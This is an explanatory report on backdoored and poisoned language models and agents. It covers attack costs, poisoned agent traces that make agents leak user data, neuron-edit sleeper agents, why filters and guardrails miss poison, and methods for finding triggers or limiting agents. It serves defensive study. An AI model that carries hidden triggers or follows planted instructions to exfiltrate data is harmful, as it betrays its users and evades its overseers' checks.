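Each attack cost less than $30 in fees for the agent and used 2,200 to 3,600 forward passes. If each pass covered 1,000 tokens, 3,600 passes through the largest, 4-billion-parameter model would take about 3 × 10¹⁶ operations and cost about 6 cents. Nearly all the money therefore paid for the agent's reasoning, which a human attacker would have had to supply. The largest of these models is small by current standards, and attacking a bigger one might take longer and cost more.

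### The cost of getting access

All these prices are marginal costs, meaning what one more attack costs someone who already has the necessary access. The full bill is

total cost = cost of access + (number of attacks × marginal cost)

Someone who downloads an open-weight model pays nothing for access. A fine-tuning customer needs an account and may lose it. Someone who publishes a backdoored model or adapter can build it for under $100 but then has to persuade people to use it, and none of the reported prices includes that effort.

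Access accounts for almost all of the cost of an attack by an insider or weight thief. Suppose, for illustration, that stealing a model's weights costs $1 million and each prompt search costs 45 cents. A single prompt would cost $1,000,000.45, while a million prompts would average $1.45 each. Making the search twenty times as expensive would add less than $9 to the cost of the first prompt. Better security around the weights would therefore deter this attacker far more than a more expensive search would.

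A thief also has to run the stolen model. At two bytes per weight, a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B fills 810 gigabytes, so it needs at least eleven processors with 80 gigabytes each, which cost $33 an hour at the assumed rent. An insider who can change the training code doesn't have even this expense, because the employer supplies the computers. The insider does risk dismissal or prosecution, and has to get the change past colleagues. The size of that risk and effort depends on the person and on the company's controls, and no rule of thumb can estimate it.

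Open weights have no access cost, so a developer can only raise the marginal cost, which starts very low. A safeguard that made fine-tuning a thousand times as expensive would raise the price in the example from 2 cents to about $20. That might discourage a casual user but not a criminal group.

Low costs don't show that attacks are common. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain Problem* (2026) found no public evidence that anyone had deliberately poisoned a widely used open model. It also points out that nobody has a reliable way to detect such tampering, so the lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring. The hospital that wants to use a stranger's adapter still can't count on cost to deter attackers. If a backdoor costs $100 to build and publish, an attacker with a one-in-a-thousand chance of gaining $100,000 breaks even on average.

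## Checking data, downloaded models and adapters before use

Training-time attacks cost too little to deter attackers, so a team has to check its data, weights and adapters before using them. *AI Data Security* (NSA, 2025) gives detailed official advice on training data. The US National Security Agency wrote it with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK. In March 2026, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) and agencies from seven other countries revised broader guidance on AI supply chains. The New Zealand edition, NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, leaves each organisation to decide which measures matter most for its own risks. A team therefore needs a threat model to choose among the checks below, because each one stops only some attackers.

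### Recording where the data came from

A provenance record lists where each document came from, when the team collected it and how it has changed since. The NSA recommends keeping this record in a signed, append-only ledger, where staff can add entries but nobody can alter old ones. It also recommends storing a hash of the data. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing even one character of the file produces a different code. The team can recompute the hash later to check whether the data has changed.

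Checking data against published hashes stops attackers who swap the data after someone has approved it. For example, an attacker could buy an expired domain that hosted part of an image dataset, as Carlini and colleagues did, and then replace the images. Hashes published with the dataset would reveal the swap.

A provenance record can't reveal that a web page was already poisoned when the crawler copied it, because the record would name the correct website and the hash would match. The record still helps the team prefer trusted sources and give less weight to anonymous web text, as Hu and colleagues suggest. If someone later finds a poisoned document, the team can also use the record to trace everything else from the same source and every model trained on it.

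Data that a company generates itself can be poisoned even when the record of its origin looks good. Developers often let a strong "teacher" agent browse websites or use software tools, then train a smaller "student" model on recordings of what it did. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) planted instructions to send private information to an outside server in the pages and tool outputs that the teacher read. When the teacher followed them, the recording became a poisoned example, although the attacker never touched the dataset.

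Training on the recordings raised the rate at which the student models obeyed the same planted instructions from 17% to 100% in a simulated customer-service job and from 41% to 92% on websites. It also made the students better at their ordinary work. Their success rate on the customer-service tasks rose from 23% to 44%, so the poisoned data looked like good data. A provenance record would list only the developer as the source unless it also included every page and tool the teacher had used.

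### Screening the data

According to TechInformed, the 2026 guidance is for organisations to quarantine and test outside data before moving it into their own systems. The NSA similarly advises checking a dataset before ingesting it, and signing it at ingestion. Screening works well against junk, openly harmful text and known attacks, but much less well against a small number of unfamiliar documents.

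The share of poisoned documents that a filter removes is its recall, so

poisoned documents left = poisoned documents planted × (1 − recall)

If an attacker plants 2,500 documents and the filter catches 99% of them, 25 are left. Hu and colleagues found that even all 2,500 documents left only a faint trace of the command backdoor. They didn't test as few as 25, but the remaining documents would probably be harmless.

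The attacker can respond by writing more documents. If there are 250,000, the same filter misses 2,500. The extra text would cost about $750 at the prices used earlier, though getting it onto the web would cost more. Hu and colleagues' main experiment used roughly 500,000 documents, and a filter would need a recall above 99.5% to miss fewer than 2,500 of them. To stop a backdoor as simple as Souly and colleagues' gibberish, which took only 250 documents, it would need a recall above 99.95%. Hu and colleagues therefore write that filters need "near-perfect recall".

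Filters also remove clean documents. Suppose a filter with 99% recall wrongly flags 1% of clean text. In a collection of 9.7 billion documents, the size of Olmo 3's after deduplication, it would flag 97 million clean documents along with 2,475 of the 2,500 poisoned ones. A developer could do without 1% of its web text, but only about one in 39,000 flagged documents would be poisoned, so even if someone reviewed them, the developer would probably never learn of the attack.

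Existing filters for agent data fall far short of 99%. Boisvert and colleagues tested four guardrail models, language models that companies publish to screen for harmful text. They tested them on poisoned examples that taught an agent to leak the user's information whenever a trigger appeared on a page or in a tool's output. The table gives the share of examples that each model flagged.

| Guardrail model | Web tasks, poisoned | Web tasks, clean | Customer service, poisoned | Customer service, clean |
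| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Granite Guardian | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0% | 0.9% |
| AprielGuard | 3.2% | 0.6% | 4.3% | 6.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 7.5% | 9.3% | 7.8% | 51.8% |

GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged clean examples more often than poisoned ones in both settings. It reacted to the addresses and card numbers that customer-service records normally contain. The poisoned action is a call to an outside server. Agents often make such calls legitimately, so a filter can recognise the poisoned one as malicious only by comparing it with the user's request.

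Filters did better in one of the tests on recordings from the planted pages, which contain the attacker's instructions in plain view. AprielGuard caught 69% of the poisoned web examples without flagging any clean ones. It would still miss about 380 of the 1,242 poisoned examples, and in a separate experiment 225 directly poisoned examples were enough for the backdoor to work at least occasionally. This suggests that the attack would survive filtering, but Boisvert and colleagues didn't retrain a model on the missed examples to check.

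A mediocre filter can sometimes defeat an attack. In the customer-service setting, the attack's success rate was 97% with 100 directly poisoned examples, 1% with 80 and 0% with 40, so filtering out 20 of the 100 would have been enough. But a developer doesn't know how many poisoned examples it has received, so it can't tell whether its filter has removed enough of them.

### Why ordinary prose is hard to filter

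Most filters look for oddities such as rare strings, chat formatting, heavy repetition or garbled language. Hu and colleagues' declarations have few of these. In one, a note about a routine software fix mentions the attacker's rule in passing. The documents vary in topic and style, so deduplication would probably remove few of them. When the trigger is also ordinary text, there is no rare string to search for.

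Such a document is poisonous because the rule it states is false or dangerous. A filter would have to evaluate the claims themselves on billions of pages, many of which describe obscure software.

Hu and colleagues conclude that this leaves little for filters to detect. That is mostly right but slightly overstated for their own attack, because all their poisoned documents include a command for running a script from the same web address. A developer could count the addresses that recur in such commands across unrelated pages and investigate the unfamiliar ones. Addresses for popular installation scripts would also recur, so someone would have to sort through the results. This method would miss attacks that slant a model's opinions, because they don't need a command.

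### Verifying downloaded weights

Microsoft distinguishes malware hidden in a downloaded model file, which can run as soon as someone loads the file, from a backdoor that the model has learned. Malware scanners can find the malware because it is ordinary malicious code. A learned backdoor exists only in the values of the model's weights, so a clean scan is no evidence against it.

The team next checks that the weights are the ones the developer released by comparing the hash of the downloaded file with the hash on the developer's own website. A digital signature adds evidence of who published the file. The developer signs the hash with a private key, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key. The NSA recommends signing training and post-training datasets with a method designed to resist quantum computers, and the same technique works for weights.

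A hash comparison reveals even the smallest change to a released model, and small changes can matter. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes research from November 2026 in which editing fewer than ten neurons turned a capable agent into a sleeper agent. The technique, called Lazarus, needs no retraining and makes the agent run an attacker's command when a trigger appears (Pogorelec, 2026, *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*). If someone edited a public model this way and uploaded the copy under a similar name, its hash would differ from the original's.

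Microsoft also found that frontier agents can detect such edits by finding anomalies in the weights. That could help when a team has no trusted hash to compare with. For example, many people download compressed or converted copies of a model, whose hashes never match the original's. It is safer to verify the original weights and compress or convert them in-house.

A valid signature shows that a file hasn't changed since someone signed it, but the file may already have been poisoned by then. If a developer trained on poisoned web pages, or planted the backdoor itself, the signature on the weights will still be valid. Signatures also fail when an attacker controls the publisher's account. *AI Security Incident Case*, a report on the Miasma worm by the security company NSFOCUS, describes how attackers used hijacked publishing credentials to give malicious software packages valid provenance signatures.

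To address poison introduced before a model's release, the NSA advises asking model developers for assurances about their training data, and strongly considering a formal certificate that it contained no known compromised data. Such a certificate offers limited assurance because a developer who hadn't noticed the poison could honestly sign it, but it does encourage developers to keep records.

Fine-tuning a downloaded model on clean data is a poor substitute for these checks. Boisvert and colleagues further trained heavily backdoored models, with a quarter or half of their original training examples poisoned, on thousands of clean examples. The backdoors still worked more than 90% of the time on customer service tasks and every time on web tasks, even though the clean web data came from the same dataset the researchers had poisoned.

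### Poisoned data and checkpoints for coding agents

Coding agents make these gaps more serious because they run commands on the user's computer. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, November 2026), also from Microsoft, explains how either a poisoned dataset or a poisoned checkpoint can make a coding agent run an attacker's code. An attacker can therefore compromise a team that trains a sound model on poisoned data, or one that trains a poisoned model on sound data. Screening the data won't catch a poisoned model, and verifying the weights helps only if the developer's release was clean.

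A separate study, *Kerkoporta* (2026), attacks Qwen models with 4 and 9 billion parameters and evaluates them in three real coding-agent programs: Claude Code, Codex and Pi. The attack first fine-tunes the models on about 2,400 coding tasks that a larger model had solved correctly, then uses reinforcement learning on 100 to 200 tasks. Because the fine-tuning examples are correct solutions, a reviewer who only checked that the code worked would have no reason to reject them.

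No check guarantees clean data, so Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to control what the agent can do. Their backdoored agent has to run a command, and the operator can restrict commands without knowing the trigger. They suggest running the agent in an isolated environment with few permissions, allowing only approved commands and asking a person to confirm risky ones. These limits would stop a backdoor that runs commands but not one that slants summaries, because writing a summary requires no special permission.

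### Reviewing adapters

A trojan adapter does its advertised job but also contains a backdoor. Hashes are less useful for checking an adapter from an anonymous publisher than for checking a well-known model, because there is no trusted original to compare it with. If a hospital downloads such an adapter, a matching hash shows only that the hospital received the file the publisher uploaded.

If editing fewer than ten neurons can plant a backdoor, even a small adapter, with thousands of adjustable numbers per layer, has ample room for one. Repairing a suspect adapter is unreliable, since Safe LoRA barely weakened the backdoored adapters in Li and colleagues' experiments.

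A reviewer should start by verifying the base model separately and checking that the adapter was made for exactly that version. The reviewer should also keep the adapter in a separate file rather than merging it into the weights, so that the model can be run with and without it. A hospital using an adapter to summarise patient notes, for example, can summarise the same notes both ways and look for differences that better summarising would not explain. This would expose an adapter that slants every summary, but it would miss one that reacts to a drug's name unless the notes mentioned that drug, so the finished model also needs its own tests.

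The hospital could also train an adapter itself, since the computing costs little compared with preparing the examples. It would then not have to trust an adapter from an anonymous publisher, but any backdoor in the base model would remain. The hospital would also still have to screen its own records and test whether the model still refuses harmful requests after training.

### Limiting who can change the training run

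Checking data and weights does little good if an insider can replace them afterwards. The NSA recommends strict access controls and a signature from each person who revises a dataset. Together with the append-only ledger, these measures make it hard for one employee to alter the data unnoticed. A team can also require signatures for changes to the training code, and have a second person approve every change to the data or code.

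These controls stop an insider acting alone and help investigators afterwards. They do not stop someone who publishes poisoned text on the web. An intruder with stolen credentials can also get past them, because the ledger would attribute the changes to the employee whose account the intruder used.

Read access to data filters also matters, because the intruders in Banerjee's scenario only had to study a company's filters to write poisoned code that would pass them. Restricting access would make this harder, but it conflicts with openness. Olmo 3's developers published their filters, which allowed Graf and colleagues to measure how much planted text would get through, and an attacker could run the same test. A filter that works only while it is secret is a weak defence, so an open developer may lose less by publishing than Banerjee's scenario implies.

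### Keeping intermediate checkpoints

Saving copies of the weights during training helps a developer find out when an attack happened and recover from it, though it doesn't stop attacks. Suppose the developer of a 32-billion-parameter model saves 64 evenly spaced checkpoints during pretraining. At two bytes per weight, each checkpoint takes 64 gigabytes, and all 64 take about 4 terabytes. If someone later finds a backdoor, the developer can test the middle checkpoint, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. Six tests narrow the search to one sixty-fourth of the data. In a mix of 5.9 trillion tokens, that still leaves about 92 billion to search, but the developer can combine the result with the provenance record and retrain from the last clean checkpoint.

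This search can identify the wrong training stage. Hu and colleagues' backdoor entered during pretraining but became visible only after supervised fine-tuning, so a developer who looked for its first appearance would blame clean fine-tuning data. To avoid this, the developer has to fine-tune each checkpoint briefly in the same way before testing it. The search works best when the poison arrived in one batch. If poisoned documents are scattered throughout the data, the backdoor may strengthen gradually, and the developer won't be able to trace it to a single interval.

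### Demonstrations, confirmed attacks and activist poisoning

The poisoned agents from Boisvert and colleagues, Microsoft and *Kerkoporta*, and the trojan adapters from Li and colleagues, are demonstrations. They show that the attacks work under the tested conditions, but not that criminals or states are using them. Semgrep found no public evidence of deliberate poisoning in any widely used open model, and that is still the best available summary of confirmed cases.

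The Miasma worm, a real attack on the software around AI models, could start when a developer merely opened a project in an editor or an AI coding tool. According to NSFOCUS, a developer opened a contaminated project folder on June 5, 2026, and 73 of Microsoft's code repositories on GitHub went offline within 105 seconds. The incident shows that attackers already exploit trust in software publishers, but it isn't evidence that anyone has put a backdoor in a model's weights.

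Pliny the Liberator put text in public code repositories, and the text reportedly affected DeepSeek's R1. This comes closer to a real case of training-data poisoning, but it was apparently the work of one researcher rather than a criminal operation.

Activists are also openly trying to poison models. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*, from August 2026, describes a growing online movement that wants to make future models less useful by feeding them misleading or corrupted material. No public measurement shows that these attempts have made a commercial model worse.

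Activists who want to damage a model in general will probably have a small effect, because they have to compete with all the clean text on the same subjects, whereas a backdoor's author can choose a trigger that clean text never contradicts. Quality filters also remove much garbled text, and a general loss of ability is the kind of damage a developer's routine tests are most likely to detect. In Graf and colleagues' experiments, clean fine-tuning removed most of the bias that untriggered poison had created. Activists who agreed on one narrow false claim and repeated it in fluent prose would have a better chance, since Zhang and colleagues' chatbots retained false facts after clean training. People who read those pages would also see the false claim, even if no model learned it.

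## Testing a finished model for hidden tampering

When records and hashes aren't enough to determine whether a model has been tampered with, an examiner has to test the model itself by prompting it and, if the weights are available, inspecting its internals. The difficulty depends on the attack. Anyone can check for missing refusals in an afternoon, but routine tests can all miss a backdoor.

### Refusals and general ability

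To test for alignment erasure, the examiner sends the same harmful requests to the suspect model and the original, with the same system prompt and sampling settings, and counts the refusals. The comparison is necessary because some untampered models refuse fewer than half of such requests. When an attacker has removed most refusals, a small test is enough. In Halloran's experiments, jailbreak-tuning cut Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate from 98% to 25%, so with 50 requests an examiner would expect about 49 refusals from the original and 12 from the altered copy.

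Smaller changes in a model's behavior take more test requests to detect. Qi and colleagues' backdoored Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 7.6% of requests without the trigger, compared with 1.5% for the original model. In a test of 50 requests, that would be about four harmful answers compared with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 330 requests, it would be 25 compared with 5, a difference almost four times its standard error. The examiner should also ask ordinary questions to check for emergent misalignment.

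Capability tests don't expose a backdoor. Hu and colleagues ran their 4-billion-parameter models through five standard benchmarks after pretraining, and the poisoned models averaged 58.5%, against 58.3% for the clean one. Once all training was complete, the models poisoned with rules in prose produced exactly the right command on 11.5% of clean test tasks, against 11.9% for the clean model. Benchmarks use ordinary prompts, and adding more barely helps if the trigger is rare. If the trigger appears in one prompt in a million, a test of 10,000 prompts has a 1% chance of including it.

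An adversarial prompt found by gradient search does not change the model's weights. The attack is visible only in the model's inputs and outputs, so the operator has to screen prompts (for instance with a perplexity filter), check the answers and log both.

### Reconstructing the trigger

An examiner who finds a trigger can demonstrate the backdoor to anyone, but there are too many possible triggers to try them all. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² strings of five tokens, so a search has to start from a much shorter list.

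*Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest to find triggers. The organisers trained five copies of Llama 2 7B to refuse harmful requests, but poisoned a quarter of the human feedback so that a different secret string switched off each copy's refusals. Teams submitted one string per copy, and a separate model scored the safety of the resulting answers. The five average scores added up to 12.0 with no string and −37.7 with the real triggers. The winning team reached −33.4 and the runner-up −29.7.

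Both teams used embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. They reasoned that training on a trigger would move its tokens' embeddings unusually far, so they compared every token's embedding across the five copies and kept the tokens whose embeddings differed most. For four of the copies, this left the winners with 33 to 62 candidate tokens. These can form at most about 900 million five-token strings, few enough for a guided search. The runner-up recovered one trigger exactly and another except for its final punctuation mark.

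The contest was easier than a real examination. The teams knew that every model had a backdoor and what it did, and the organisers gave hints about the strings. They also had five models that shared an origin but had different triggers, which Rando and colleagues concede an examiner is unlikely to have.

One of the winners' strings worked better than the real trigger and shared no tokens with it. A string that disables refusals therefore does not prove that a model has a backdoor, because a gradient search can find such strings in clean models too. An examiner should also try the string on a trusted model of the same family, where a planted trigger ought to have very little effect.

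Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, present a scanner from Microsoft that needs no sibling models and assumes nothing about the trigger or the attacker's aim. It exploits the tendency of models to memorise the examples that planted their backdoor. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue, 510 times with different sampling settings. Backdoored models often recite poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner collects strings that recur in this output, puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts and computes

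score = γ × (attention to the string) + δ × (randomness of the output) + ζ × (log-probability of the normal reply)

where γ, δ and ζ are fixed weightings and a low score is suspicious. Attention measures how much one token influences the processing of another. In a backdoored model, the tokens of the prompt pay little attention to the trigger, the output becomes more predictable, and the reply the model would normally give becomes improbable. The scanner keeps the ten lowest-scoring strings and reports a backdoor if any of them changes the model's answers enough.

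Bullwinkel and colleagues first tested it on backdoors that make a model repeat one fixed sentence.

| Model | Backdoored versions | Detected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 270M | 6 | 5 |
| Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 4 |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 10 |
| Three others | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 41 | 36 |

The method flagged none of 13 clean models and found a working trigger in five of six models with a backdoor that made them write insecure code.

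The scanner doesn't need the exact trigger, because backdoors often respond to fragments of it. In the Gemma model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the original trigger could draw harmful responses from backdoored models. An attacker could train the model further to make the backdoor less responsive to inexact triggers.

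The scanner needs the model's files, so a customer of a closed model can't use it. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and recommends using it alongside other defences. All the backdoors in the tests were inserted by fine-tuning. A model poisoned during pretraining was also trained on billions of other documents, so it may be much less likely to reproduce the few poisoned ones.

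Triggers that are topics or situations are even harder to detect. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about a fictional series. Of 512 texts the model generated freely, only one was related to this trigger. The test used one sampling setting instead of the scanner's 510, but it suggests that models leak a topic far less readily than a repeated string.

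Qin, Hua and colleagues studied an easier case, in which the examiner knows the harmful action but not what triggers it. Their methods search for changes to the activations that make the model take the action, then interpret those changes with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into more readable features. In toy models, the methods recovered triggers based on meaning, but they failed in more realistic models.

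### Probes on internal activations

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input. A simple probe uses a direction, like the refusal direction, found by comparing the model's activations on two contrasting sets of prompts. It flags a prompt when the projection of its activations onto that direction exceeds a set threshold.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which probes predicted when deliberately backdoored models were about to misbehave. Their AUC was above 99%, meaning that a triggered prompt almost always scored higher than a normal one. Some of the probes were built from generic pairs of contrasting prompts that contained no information about the trigger.

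A probe can only score the prompts it receives. Bullwinkel and colleagues object that such methods need prompts that activate the backdoor, and an examiner doesn't have them. Probes therefore suit an operator, who can score every prompt in daily use, better than an examiner with limited time and a test set. The models in the experiment were also built for research, and a real backdoor may not produce such a clear signal.

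The choice of contrast could also matter, because a probe designed to recognise harmful requests might miss those that contain the trigger. According to *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, adding the trigger to a harmful request makes its activations resemble those of a harmless one.

A feature that reliably detects a backdoor's trigger may be useless for removing the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used sparse autoencoders to study models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Some features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Removing other features later in the model's processing could suppress it.

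### Comparison with a trusted checkpoint

An examiner who has the original model can compare the suspect model against it to look for changes, but tampering is hard to distinguish because legitimate fine-tuning also changes a great deal.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks for the trigger in the weights without running the suspect at all. The method subtracts the trusted weights from the suspect's and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. The raw measurements are nearly useless, because they depend mostly on the base model. In two unrelated clean fine-tunes, they had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's value with its values in a handful of clean fine-tunes:

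z = (value in the suspect − average in clean models) / (standard deviation in clean models)

Suppose "the" has a value of 9 in the suspect model and averages 8.5 in clean models, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Its z-score is 1. If "teapot" has a value of 3 in the suspect model and averages 1 in clean models, with a standard deviation of 0.2, its z-score is 10. "Teapot" is therefore the better candidate, even though its value is lower.

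In two models with about 360 million parameters, the top-ranked candidate was part of the real trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors. Khilar fixed the procedure before creating these triggers, which makes the result more convincing. But the models were very small, they all learned one artificial task, and the trigger appeared in 12.5% of the training prompts. An attacker who knew the test could train the model to defeat it without weakening the backdoor.

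The test detects a trace of the trigger but not the mechanism that makes the backdoor work. When Khilar restored every weight the test examines to its original value, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time.

An adapter already records how the weights differ from the base model's, so this kind of test would suit the hospital well. Earlier detectors examine adapters in this way, but Khilar reports that they only indicate whether an adapter is poisoned, without identifying the trigger, and that they need many adapters known to be clean or poisoned for calibration. The AUC of one such approach fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion.

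Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, compare outputs instead of weights. They look for poison of the *PoisonForge* type, which makes a model insert the attacker's content whenever it does a certain task. Their method covers 141 tasks. For each one, it gives both models the same text and measures how far their next-token probabilities differ, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

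JS = ½ KL(p, m) + ½ KL(q, m)

Here p and q are the two sets of probabilities, m is their average, and KL(p, m) is the sum of p × ln(p/m) over all tokens. The divergence is 0 if both models give the same probabilities, and about 0.10 if one gives two words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 while the other gives both 0.5.

The method takes the three tasks with the largest average divergence and samples answers from both models. It reports poisoning if some word or phrase appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers and in none of the base model's. Sun and colleagues tested it on 216 poisoned models from two families. The method detected strong attacks more reliably than weak ones and raised few false alarms on clean models.

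The examiner needs only query access to a service that reveals token probabilities. But the list of tasks must include the poisoned one, and the 60% threshold suits attacks that affect a whole task. If 2% of the hospital's notes mention the drug an attacker cares about, slanted wording would appear in at most 2% of the summaries.

Both comparisons also depend on a clean reference. If poison enters during pretraining, the base model already contains it, so comparing that model with a fine-tuned version may reveal nothing.

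### Audits and false alarms

Auditors combine such tests with open-ended questioning. An organiser can measure their skill by planting a behaviour without telling them what it is. The 2024 contest was a limited audit of this kind, and the scores of its 12 teams varied widely. The winners came within five points of the score for the real triggers, while the bottom three finished within three points of the score for submitting nothing. A failed search may therefore reflect the auditors' skill more than the model. The auditors' access to the model also matters. Audits limited to queries missed the narrow loyalty in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*.

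Every model in the contest had a backdoor, so the results can't show how often auditors would wrongly flag a clean one. A company that commissions an audit could plant harmless backdoors in some copies of a model, mix those copies with clean ones and give the auditors the set unlabelled. This would measure both detections and false alarms, but only for the kinds of backdoor the company thought to plant.

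False alarms matter because backdoored models are probably rare. Suppose that 1 model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and that a test detects 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. Among 100,000 models, 100 have a backdoor and the test flags 90 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 clean models. The share of flagged models that really have a backdoor is

90 / (90 + 999) = 8.3%

so about eleven in twelve alarms are false. A clean result, meanwhile, lowers the chance of a backdoor from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 9,900.

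The share of flagged models or adapters that really have a backdoor depends heavily on how common backdoors are. If 1 in 10 adapters from anonymous publishers had one, about 91% of the adapters flagged by the same test would be backdoored. Nobody knows the true rate for either models or adapters.

It also depends on the false-alarm rate, which is hard to measure with few clean models. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still pass 13 in a row about one time in 18, so Microsoft's result doesn't rule out a rate that high. At that rate, fewer than 1 in 200 flagged models in the example would have a backdoor. Scanners that reconstruct the trigger have an advantage over those that return only a verdict, because the examiner can check a false alarm in minutes by trying the reconstructed string.

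### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that a model can contain a backdoor that no practical test can detect, if certain cryptographic problems are as hard as experts believe. In the paper's example, a bank hires a company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by making tiny changes to it.

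Their first construction uses digital signatures and works with any classifier. The altered classifier checks whether minor details of the application, such as the last digits of the amount, contain a valid signature. If they do, it gives the answer the attacker wants. Otherwise it behaves like the original. Only the holder of the private key can produce a valid signature, so no efficient algorithm without the key can find even one application on which the two classifiers differ. A bank that can only submit applications therefore can't detect the backdoor, but one that inspects the weights might.

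Goldwasser and colleagues also built backdoors that withstand inspection of the weights and training data, but only for simple models whose first layer consists of random numbers. The attacker tampers only with these numbers and trains the model honestly. The bank could distinguish the tampered numbers from genuine random ones only by solving a problem that cryptographers consider intractable.

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extends this stronger result to neural networks in general. Kalavasis and colleagues assume the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and of indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs that behave identically. They also assume that honest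 developers scramble their models before release, so a scrambled network arouses no suspicion. The version for language models also needs a function that hides messages in ordinary-looking text. They describe the constructions as purely theoretical.

In practice, developers of open-weight models publish ordinary weights, so a scrambled model would be suspicious for that reason alone. Most attackers also plant backdoors with poisoned examples, which limits how well they can hide the rule that triggers the backdoor.

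*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves such a limit for attackers who influence training only through the labels of poisoned examples. If training on labelled examples can teach a model to recognise triggers, a defender with as many labelled examples can train a model the same way to recognise them equally well. Poisoning can't plant a rule that is too hard for anyone to learn from examples.

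Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023 as prompts. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under a hard rule, whether a list was a trigger depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers. With 10,000 triggers in the training data, the backdoored models distinguished triggers from other lists with 86% to 94% accuracy under the easy rule, and the defender's models did so with 85% to 93% accuracy. Under the hard rule, neither the backdoored models nor the defender's models did better than chance.

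The theorem assumes the defender has labelled triggers, which an examiner lacks. Kaneko therefore also tried a trigger-reconstruction tool that collects examples from the backdoored model. The tool worked for triggers made of up to eight separate strings but usually failed at ten. The practical barrier is finding any examples of the trigger, and an attacker can make that hard without cryptography.

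The theorem also doesn't cover attackers who write the weights directly. Kaneko cites work by Draguns and colleagues, who built cryptographic functions into a transformer, the type of network that language models use. A skilled publisher of models might be able to plant a cryptographically protected backdoor, but a web author or data supplier who relies on labels can't.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

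If detection can fail, an examiner might treat every model as though it had a backdoor and try to remove the backdoor. The experiments on persistence showed that ordinary fine-tuning on clean data does not do this reliably. Adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model against them, can make backdoors harder to detect. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that this happened in *Sleeper Agents*.

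Newer methods target what backdoors have in common inside a model. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) proposes that the defender plant a backdoor with a known trigger. The known and unknown backdoors are supposed to share internal mechanisms, so removing the known one should also disable the other. Related work supports this premise by showing that known and unknown backdoors in one model can produce similar activations. The neuron-pruning defence instead removes the neurons that matter most to the backdoor. In latent adversarial training, the defender disturbs the model's activations to encourage bad behaviour while training it to behave well regardless. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that a targeted form of this training improved backdoor removal without knowledge of the trigger.

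Without the trigger, a defender cannot measure a backdoor's success rate before and after a repair, and so cannot tell whether any of these methods worked. One repair method tested by Li and colleagues made a backdoor stronger. The defender can plant several harmless backdoors of different kinds, apply the repair and count how many survive. This evidence is indirect, and it is weaker if the repair itself relies on planted backdoors.

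Goldwasser and colleagues suggest two ways to make detection unnecessary. The provider could prove mathematically that it ran an agreed training procedure on agreed data, with random numbers that the customer supplied or could verify. Such proofs require far more computation than the training itself, and they don't help a customer who relies on the provider to choose the procedure. For classifiers, the customer could instead add random noise to each input to mask a small hidden signal. This works only if the customer knows roughly how large the signal is, and such noise has no obvious equivalent for prompts, where changing one word can change the meaning.

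### Limiting what a deployed agent can do

An operator who can't rule out a backdoor can still restrict the agent's commands, as Hu and colleagues recommend. Filtering the trigger out of the agent's input would be much less practical, because the more effective of their two triggers was an ordinary file path, which the agent often needs to do its job.

The attacker's command downloads a script and runs it. Isolating the agent confines the script's effects, and narrow permissions limit what a stolen password can access. A list of approved commands can also block downloads from unfamiliar addresses. Checking the script once is no substitute for these measures, because the attacker can replace it afterward.

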